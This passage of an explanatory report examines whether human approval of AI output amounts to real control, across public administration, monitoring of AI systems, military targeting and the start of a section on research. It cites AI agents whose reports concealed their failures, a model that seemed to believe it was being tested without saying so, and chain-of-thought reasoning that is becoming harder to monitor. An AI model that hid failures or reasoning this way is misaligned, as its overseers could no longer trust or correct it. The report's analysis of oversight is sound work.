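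Training newcomers without AI would address the better-documented problem, but it is hard to enforce. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's programming study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After a more explicit warning, about a quarter still did. The researchers eventually switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A police academy or a court that trains its clerks would probably need similar supervision. The mathematics trial suggests that learners could instead use a tool that guides them without doing the work.

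Withholding AI from trainees also has a drawback for the people they serve. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. At hospitals where AI became available, the share of examinations that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while at the other hospitals it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. A trainee who works without AI may therefore miss growths that it would have caught. However, an editorial published with the study warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes the AI away. A hospital could partly avoid this conflict by training people on recorded examinations, or by having a colleague with AI check the trainee's work before the patient leaves.

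Institutions could also test whether staff understand the work they produce with AI. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that a polished essay or report no longer proves that its author understood it, so assessors should examine whether people can explain and defend it. In Nevada, for instance, a referee might have to justify an AI-drafted ruling to a senior colleague, without using the tool, before signing it. Yao supports the proposal with argument rather than a trial. The two programmers who questioned the assistant about its code provide slight evidence for it, since they began in the same way as those who delegated everything but ended up understanding far more. The examiners would need to know the work themselves, so an institution would have to introduce such tests while it still has people who do.

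Some skills are not worth preserving. Few people still need to use logarithm tables or navigate by the stars, and Yao accepts that AI will make more skills obsolete. A doctor need not work out every risk score by hand, but should know enough to notice when a score is implausible. Yao therefore asks what an exercise was for. An institution can drop an exercise that only yielded a product once a machine supplies that product, but if the exercise also taught people to judge evidence and recognize a bad result, they need to learn that in some other way. A police force loses little if its analysts forget how to plot crimes on a paper map, but much more if they can no longer tell that a cluster appeared because officers changed how they record crime.

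## When human approval is not control

Institutions that delegate work to AI usually keep a person to approve the results. That person provides human control only if they can notice a wrong result and stop it. Even a well-trained reviewer may be unable to do either. Reviewers need information that does not come from the AI, enough time, competence in the work, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. They can lose any of these while the written procedure stays the same.

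### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who reads only an AI's summary of a file can check whether the summary supports the recommendation, but not whether the summary leaves out an important document. Nevada's referees hear each appeal themselves, so they know things about a case that did not come from the tool. They would lose that advantage if the state let software summarize the hearings too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review of research on automation and oversight, cites AI agents whose reports concealed their failures, and experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would do whatever its plan said.

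Competence helps a great deal, but competent reviewers can still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden fault. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they missed 43 of 71 hidden faults. Beginners resolved 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Programmers with more experience of AI agents did no better than the others.

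Reviewers may have formal authority to refuse but no practical way to do so. The Dutch agency that collected traffic fines had no means of reducing a fine, however unfair. An office can also make rejecting a recommendation much harder than accepting it, for instance by requiring one click to accept but a written justification and a supervisor's signature to reject.

A daily quota penalizes any reviewer who stops to investigate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers drop such quotas and that nobody give an approval they benefit from. Reviewers also have a personal reason to agree with the AI. If they overrule it and are wrong, they must defend their own decision, but if they accept a wrong recommendation, they can point to the software.

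That excuse may not protect them when the harm is serious. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described what she calls the "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Suppose a referee has four minutes to read an AI-drafted ruling, misses a serious mistake and signs it. The referee's signature is on the ruling, although managers set the pace and a company built the tool. If the agency dismisses the referee and changes nothing else, the next referee will probably make the same kind of mistake.

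Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that accountable people need access to the evidence, the authority to decide and the opportunity to respond. They add that ignorance is not a general excuse, because an organisation may have a duty to acquire the knowledge it lacks. In the referee's case, that would put much of the responsibility on the agency.

### How volume defeats review

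An invented example shows what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have a total of 4,800 minutes a day. Their office used to handle 600 cases a day, and with a faster AI system it handles 12,000. The AI gets 2% of cases wrong at both volumes, but the reviewers miss 30% of the errors at the slower pace and 90% at the faster one.

| | 600 cases a day | 12,000 cases a day |
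|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 8 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Cases the AI gets wrong | 12 | 240 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 8.4 | 24 |
| Errors the reviewers miss | 3.6 | 216 |

Missed errors rise sixtyfold, because there are twenty times as many cases and the reviewers miss three times the share of errors. The office's records might still look good, because a person has approved every case and the reviewers now correct almost three times as many errors a day as before.

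The office would need 200 reviewers to go back to eight minutes per case. A more accurate AI could also bring missed errors back down to 3.6 a day. If reviewers kept working at the faster pace, the AI's error rate would have to fall from one case in 50 to one in 3,000.

The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the fault. Those who succeeded also spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed the fault, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their on-screen activity could therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

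### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers with plenty of time may still trust the AI too much. Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation when the available evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission), as when a benefits officer stops a payment because software has labelled the claim fraudulent, although the file contains proof that it is honest. It can also lead people to overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, describes both errors among people who used older automated systems in settings such as aviation. It also cites evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis, although the strength of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface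 and how accountable people are.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people do not consult contrary evidence that is readily available. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. An office might reduce the weak form by showing the evidence more prominently, but this would do little for people who have already seen it, who may be following the machine because they fear the consequences of refusing.

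People tend to become less watchful when a system is nearly always right. Mitchell and colleagues draw this conclusion from decades of research on automation, recent studies of programmers, and programmers' own accounts of supervising AI agents. According to an older review summarized in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), people become complacent because they pay less attention to what they have automated. This can be sensible for the individual, because a busy person has little reason to do the next check carefully if 49 in 50 find nothing. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked the AI's work at first, then stopped after seeing that it was good.

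In the programming experiment, programmers seemed to become less watchful within minutes. Those who had just dealt with an obvious failure resolved the hidden fault in the next task 12 times out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved it only once in 11 attempts. The result needs repeating, because the numbers are small and come from a single experiment, and because the programmers did about equally well overall whether the hidden fault came before or after the obvious failure.

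*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* offers some further evidence. In this study, a driving system failed at the end of a series of drives in which it had been reliable. Of 22 drivers, 19 took over only after passing a speed limit sign too fast, and two hit an obstacle. The late reactions alone do not prove that the system's reliability made the drivers careless, since someone new to it might have been just as slow.

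Reviewers are poor judges of whether they have missed something. Programmers rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a hidden fault. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they resolved the fault and 3.5 when they missed it. An institution would therefore learn more by asking reviewers what they checked than how sure they are.

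Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's correct recommendation. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people working with AI often do worse than the AI would alone. If reviewers can only accept or reject a yes-or-no recommendation, too much trust cannot explain this, because a reviewer who accepted everything would do exactly as well as the AI. Reviewers who do worse must have rejected more right recommendations than wrong ones.

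In the invented office, reviewers at the slower pace catch 8.4 errors a day. If they also overrule more than 1.4% of the 588 correct results, they create more errors than they remove. If the AI made a tenth as many mistakes, that threshold would fall to about 0.14%. Human approval therefore becomes harder to defend on accuracy alone as AI improves.

People should sometimes not intervene in an automated process. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can still test and change the flight computer, and a bad launch is obvious at once. Removing the human check is much riskier in a benefits office, where a wrong refusal may go unnoticed unless the claimant complains.

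### Can AI supervise AI?

If people cannot read 12,000 cases a day, an AI system could explain its decisions to them, or a second system could check the first. But *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of the research, concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias.

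Training could make the explanations even less useful. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which may make the next reviewers less careful. They describe this feedback loop as a possibility and have not shown that it is happening.

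Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside an AI model as it works, to try to avoid relying on the system's own account. Many hoped to explain the model's whole mechanism, but this has proved difficult. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team at Anthropic has turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

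Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a snapshot of the activity in words and another to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the original. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported the finding.

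The translations still require some trust. The training does not explicitly reward a description for being true or readable, and both translating models begin as copies of the model they are meant to explain. Lindsey reports that tools that translate internal activity are now the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

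Supervisors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer (the chain of thought). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended this as a promising way to catch an intention to misbehave, but warned that it might not last. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) indicates that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that the problem will grow as models become more intelligent, partly because models that are better at predicting text can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write, and it describes both measures as imperfect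 stand-ins for how easily people can monitor a model.

A second AI system can restore some human control if it directs people to the cases that most need their attention. Suppose a monitor in the invented office selects 600 of the 12,000 cases, and the ten reviewers spend eight minutes on each. If those 600 include 80% of the errors, the reviewers catch about 134 errors a day, compared with 24 when they spend 24 seconds on every case. If the monitor misses the same kinds of errors as the first system and its selection includes only 20% of all errors, they catch about 34. If the selection includes less than about one error in seven, they would catch more by reviewing every case.

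The office needs to check how well the monitor finds errors. If the reviewers find few errors in the cases it selects, the monitor may be missing them or there may be few to find. An eleventh reviewer could check a random sample of 60 cases a day from those the monitor did not select, spending eight minutes on each. Over 20 working days, this reviewer would find about 4 errors if the monitor's selection included 80% of all errors, and about 14 if it included only 20%. The sample costs one more salary, and it gives people a measure of the monitor that does not depend on another AI system.

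Without such a sample, the office has only moved its trust from one machine to another. A longer chain of systems may be even harder to check. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an AI agent may carry out any request that breaks none of its explicit rules, so a small misunderstanding can pass from one agent to the next without any of them questioning it. The risk is smaller where people can easily verify the result, as with a mathematical proof, but they can rarely verify a decision about someone's benefits or guilt so easily. Even with an excellent monitor, people lack control if they don't have the authority to act on its warnings.

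### Designing better checks

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to improve oversight of AI agents and call for more work to evaluate these methods. Most are proposals, based on research into how people work with other kinds of software.

One proposal is to plant known errors among the AI's results and count how many the reviewers catch. In the busy office, reviewers would catch only about 10 of 100 planted errors, revealing a 90% miss rate that the ordinary records don't show. Managers could then reduce the workload or retrain the staff. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, so the office would need people who know how the AI goes wrong. Someone would also have to remove any planted errors the reviewers missed before those errors affected a real claimant.

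The programming experiment partly tested this idea. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their solutions had performed. The programmers then resolved 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since no group did the same tasks without feedback. If watchfulness fades after one correct result, an office would also have to plant errors often.

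Reviewers could also record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and lets the institution measure how often the AI changes reviewers' minds. Many judges must give written reasons, but this offers similar protection only if they work out the reasons without the AI. Romeo and Conti found evidence that people who put more effort into verification are less complacent about wrong AI advice, which supports the general approach. However, deciding first takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance. An institution might therefore have reviewers decide first only for its most serious decisions and a random sample of the rest.

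Limiting how many cases each reviewer handles would protect the time that every other measure requires. If the invented office allowed each reviewer no more than 60 cases a day, it would have to hire more people, process fewer cases or admit that no person examines most of them. With that admission, the public would at least know what kind of oversight it is getting, which it can't learn from a 24-second approval. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that institutions save human approval for decisions that need judgment, and schedule breaks so that reviewers stay alert.

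Managers can watch for signs that a limit is too high, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers who know that managers are timing them might also leave a case open while they do something else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies the same idea to a whole company. It proposes public figures, verified by outside evaluators, on how well people oversee AI agents inside a laboratory.

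An independent second channel is a way to find errors without relying on the original AI or its reviewer. A claimant might appeal to an official who reads the original documents, or a separate team might audit random cases. Journalists provided an unofficial channel of this kind when they exposed the Dutch student grants algorithm. An appeals office that reads only the same AI-written summary is not independent, because it won't see a document that the summary left out.

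A second check adds much more when it is independent of the first. If two careful reviewers each miss 30% of errors for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 9%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and nearly always agrees, the two still miss almost 30%. Two hurried reviewers who each miss 90% would together miss 81% even if they were independent, so the busy office would gain little from a second check unless it also gave the reviewers more time.

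## Military targeting and command

The American and Israeli armed forces both use AI to find and propose targets, and both insist that people make the final decision to strike. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, who wrote during the war with Iran in March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, but that AI could cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. Whether those humans are in control depends largely on how a proposed target is handled before they see it.

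### One target, step by step

Suppose an army is hunting for rocket launchers, and one is on a truck parked beside a warehouse. The table shows in simplified form how the army deals with it. Real procedures differ between armies.

| Step | What people did before | What people do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Chose where drones and satellites looked | Much the same |
| Detection | Watched the video and spotted the truck | Check objects that the software has marked |
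| Fusion | Compared reports from different units by hand | Read one screen that combines the feeds |
| Ranking | Argued over which targets mattered most | Set the criteria and review a ranked list |
| Proposed action | Worked out which weapon to use | Choose from options that the software offers |
| Legal review | Searched maps and lists for civilian sites, then judged the likely harm | Judge the likely harm after software has searched the lists |
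| Approval | A commander decided | A commander decides, often sooner |
| Strike | A crew fired | A crew fires |
| Damage assessment | Compared images from before and after | Check changes that the software has marked |

The approval step looks almost the same in both columns. The main change comes earlier, where people used to produce the information themselves and now review what the software produces.

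Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought AI into American targeting, was originally meant to detect objects. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the project's first models did so with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%.

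Correctly detecting a vehicle does not establish who is inside it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 American raid near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

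Fusion might add a phone signal that places a known fighter near the warehouse. This makes the case against the truck look stronger, but it is stronger only if the phone report and the video are independent. If an analyst linked the fighter's name to the warehouse because of the same video, the screen shows one piece of evidence twice. In 2003, an officer comparing the reports by hand might have noticed the repetition.

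Software can also help with the legal review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for sites on the No Strike List, a worldwide register of certain civilian facilities. Users choose the radius and can add other lists. But the register can be out of date. If a warehouse became a clinic last month, the search may find nothing, and the reviewer will see that the target passed the check.

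### Options the commander never sees

Before the commander sees the truck, the software may have discarded dozens of other vehicles and several other ways to deal with this one. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes how the system decides which options reach the commander, who then approves the only one on the screen. The army might have followed the truck to a depot with ten launchers, or looked again and found that it carried drilling equipment, but the commander cannot weigh these possibilities if the system does not present them.

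Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes automation bias from cases in which contrary evidence never reaches the commander. Patriot missile crews showed automation bias in Iraq in 2003, when they trusted automated threat classifications over other people's observations and helped cause two friendly aircraft to be shot down. Training crews to be more sceptical might prevent such an error, but it does much less for a commander who has no sign that an alternative exists.

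The evidence for the triage trap is mostly anecdotal. In one training exercise, Talbert's team used AI to monitor hotel cameras, and a role-player in a simple disguise left through a side exit with his head lowered. The system gave that camera a low priority. An analyst later rewound the footage by hand and recognized the man by his uneven walk. The exercise shows how filtering can hide the right answer, but not how often it does.

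Human staffs also filter reports, since no general reads them all. But a general can ask a staff officer what they left out, and another officer may object to an omission. Software could in principle do better by recording everything it discarded and why, but that helps only if someone reads the record and knows which intelligence came from software. According to an account of Israel's targeting division in the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was derived. A commander reading such reports can't know when to ask what an algorithm left out.

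### What armies gain

Armies accept these risks because the gains are large. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines drone video, radar, satellite images and text for commanders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do with 20 people work that had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003, the year of the invasion of Iraq. The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because networks and databases also improved over the following two decades.

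Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal, long-term programme. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days.

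That is about 340 targets a day. Ten minutes of attention for each would take 57 hours a day, or seven commanders on eight-hour shifts, which an army could easily provide. The number of targets alone therefore does not show that commanders approved them carelessly. Letting those commanders check the evidence independently would be much harder, because they would have to do part of the work that the software had saved.

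AI may also prevent mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Trusting the system would have saved the airliner, but trust in an automated system contributed to the loss of the two aircraft in 2003. Crews therefore need some way to tell when to trust these systems.

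AI can reduce the rate of mistaken strikes and still increase their total number if it allows more strikes. For example, if it halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but allows four times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes doubles. There is little evidence from actual wars on whether AI lowers that share.

### Iran and the Minab school

The deadliest reported error of the war with Iran was a strike on a school in the city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, according to *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University (Qalyoen, 2026). Qalyoen mentions AI involvement only as a possibility reported by others, and notes that the Pentagon said it was investigating.

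American forces used Maven heavily in the campaign, so it may have proposed the school as a target, but a school can also end up on a target list because of an old map, a mistaken informant or a typing error. To establish AI's role, investigators would have to determine which system or person nominated the building, what data they used, and what the reviewers saw before they approved it. Even if Maven only displayed an outdated record that a human analyst had entered, speed could have contributed to the mistake by leaving people less time to notice it.

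### Gaza

Israel used several AI systems to choose targets in Gaza. Gospel proposed sites, and the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) notes that Israeli officials credited Gospel with a large increase in the number of targets, from about 50 a year. Lavender proposed people. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of a +972 Magazine investigation, it scored every Gazan from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. Another program, Where's Daddy, alerted soldiers when a suspect had gone home.

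The Israeli army announced that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, more than twice as many as in the 51 days of the 2014 war. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that a shortage of approved targets had limited the bombing until AI supplied more. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper account that, two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel also contends that when officers approve targets in seconds, their signatures reveal little about who is being killed or why.

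The exchange supports part of this argument, since the lack of approved targets evidently slowed the army down. But Netanyahu reportedly answered that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down, which suggests he might have pressed for heavy bombing even without AI. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) treats this as an open question.

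Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, is more worried about legal strikes. The laws of war permit an army to attack enemy fighters but do not require it to attack all of them, and armies have often held back simply because they could not find more targets. He and Yuval Shany argue in an article that AI weakens this restraint. If a human team finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, an army can come much closer to the legal limit without breaking any rule. They suggest presuming that AI-assisted strikes are illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allowing them only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that this could encourage the other side to hide among civilians.

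The reports of approvals within seconds are disputed. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Washington Post investigation, judge that the reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the Israeli military responds to a critical film by saying that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. The military is an interested party, as are some of its accusers, and the public has no time-stamped record of approvals that could settle the dispute.

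If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was where to set the threshold. To see how much depends on it, suppose an imaginary territory has a million adults, 30,000 of them fighters, and a system scores every adult.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters selected | 27,000 (90%) | 28,500 (95%) |
| Civilians selected | 9,700 (1%) | 29,100 (3%) |
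| Share of the list who are civilians | 26% | 51% |

The looser threshold adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians to the list. A commander makes this choice once, perhaps under pressure to find more targets, and it affects tens of thousands of people. Officers reviewing individual names could still remove the civilians, but only if they had enough time and evidence other than the score. The length of each review therefore matters whichever account of Gaza is correct.

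### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there, which Manson dates to December 2017. Airwars, which collects reports of civilian harm, counted alleged US strikes in the two years on either side of that date. The figures below come from The Intercept's version, as cited in Bot Mutiny.

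| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, roughly 35 more than before. The rest of the 54 additional deaths came from more deaths per strike. There is no sign in these figures that Maven made strikes safer, as its advocates had promised it would.

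A simple comparison of strikes before and after Maven cannot show that it made them more dangerous either, because any of several other changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths from each. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

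A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and may not know. Airwars (2026) investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. He appears to be the first civilian the US military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike. Yet a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes. Without a record of which strikes used AI, the military can't learn whether AI makes its strikes more or less accurate, and has little basis for correcting the system.

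### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

Experiments can test how people respond to AI advice without wartime records. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or under, had some university education and had done the same task in an earlier survey. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

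Across all rounds with advice, the cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the public 23%. Kahn and colleagues also report lower rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, evidently calculated from a different base. By either measure, the cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public.

A change of mind can be correct, so the error rates are more informative. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could see every feature they needed, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2% for the subset of these rounds in which the AI was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

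Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This conclusion seems unreliable because the error rates appear to include rounds in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The rates are based on 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce (about 524 and 1,560). If so, someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust.

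The cadets' lower rate of automation bias does not depend on that problem, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and familiarity with AI explain it. However, the cadets were also far better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The adjustment for practice scores only partly addresses this difference in skill. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when ChatGPT had not yet made AI advice familiar. Encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between them.

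*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a more realistic task and people already in the military. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants received intelligence from either the system or human officers, then decided whether to approve strikes. Shereshevsky reports that they approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from people, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

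The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information behind the recommendation. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes this as more thoughtful evaluation. But greater trust is an improvement only when the recommendation is sound, and Romeo and Conti found that explanations often fail to improve decisions. The comparison also measures trust in AI relative to human officers, so it would not show whether participants trusted both too much.

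Both experiments are evidence against the common assumption that soldiers naturally defer to machines, but they are weaker evidence about what happened in Gaza. In the aircraft task the AI was wrong about half the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. An officer in a war may see hundreds of recommendations, know that the system is usually right, and answer to a superior who wants more targets. Kahn and colleagues also warn that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants. A sceptical officer following such procedures might approve a target in seconds.

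### Rules for weapons and for advice

The main American policy on autonomy in warfare, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons and requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous ones let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack a target without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not specify how long a person must spend on a decision or what information they must see.

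Critics argue that the directive misses the way AI now affects most strikes. Maven helps people choose a target but does not fire weapons. A crew may then attack the target with an ordinary bomb, which lacks the kind of autonomy the directive covers. The directive does mention functions such as pointing out and prioritizing targets, but as parts of a weapon system. An army's weapons can therefore comply with the directive while its officers rely on separate software for nearly everything they know about a target. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that decision support has received much less attention than autonomous weapons.

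*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a September 2026 congressional hearing on the problem. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, because the person who presses it may be unable to challenge the recommendation. An international treaty might not address this problem either, because, according to The Intercept, the definition under discussion at the United Nations in November 2026 covered only systems that both select a target and strike it.

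There are reasons to treat software that advises commanders differently from weapons. The legal scholar Tal Mimran, whom AFCEA quotes on Gospel, calls it "neither a weapon nor a decision-making system", since commanders may disregard what it recommends. The laws of war bind those commanders whatever software they use, and a rule that treated every map and database as a weapon would be unworkable. But Mimran's distinction assumes that commanders can disregard a recommendation in practice, which Mysyshyn doubts. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that calls for users of any military AI, which would include decision support, to be trained against automation bias, but the declaration has no means of enforcement.

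Talbert proposes several checks that could apply to decision support. The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorizes the strike. Analysts should record their own judgment before they see how confident the AI is, and the decision-maker should state in one sentence why this target qualifies now. Designers should make questioning a target as easy as approving it, so an officer doesn't need five clicks to question it and only one to approve it. None of these checks would reveal an option that the software had already discarded, so Talbert also wants doctrine to require systems to show competing explanations and alternative targets for certain decisions.

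A random sample, like the one that tested the monitor in the invented office, could show how often the filter hides a better option. The army would need people who can still do the 2003 team's work from raw video and reports. It would also need to record which strikes used AI, so it could compare their results with those of other strikes.

Talbert accepts that some of these checks are impractical when defenders have only seconds to respond, as with an incoming missile or drone swarm. An army that fears a faster enemy may be tempted to extend that exception to planned strikes. In the case of the truck beside the warehouse, whether the exception applies depends on whether the truck is about to fire. If it has been parked there since yesterday, the army probably has time to find out what is inside the warehouse.

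## Scientific research

Scientists, unlike soldiers under attack, usually have time to check an AI system's output. In mathematics, a computer can even do the checking. But people can collect correct results without understanding them. A field that does this for long enough may run short of people who can explain the results, build on them or decide what to study next.

### Four products of research

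Research produces correct results, explanations of why they are correct, trained researchers, and choices about what to study. Until recently, the same work usually produced all four. A student who spent three years proving a theorem usually finished with the theorem, an understanding of why it was true, the skill to prove others, and a few questions to pursue. Universities could reward published theorems and get the rest as well. The theorem was a proxy measure, something easy to record that stands in for a goal that is hard to record.

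AI can now supply the theorem without the rest.

| Product | What AI supplies | What may shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | Proofs, programs and analyses in large numbers | Little, where a computer or an experiment can check them |
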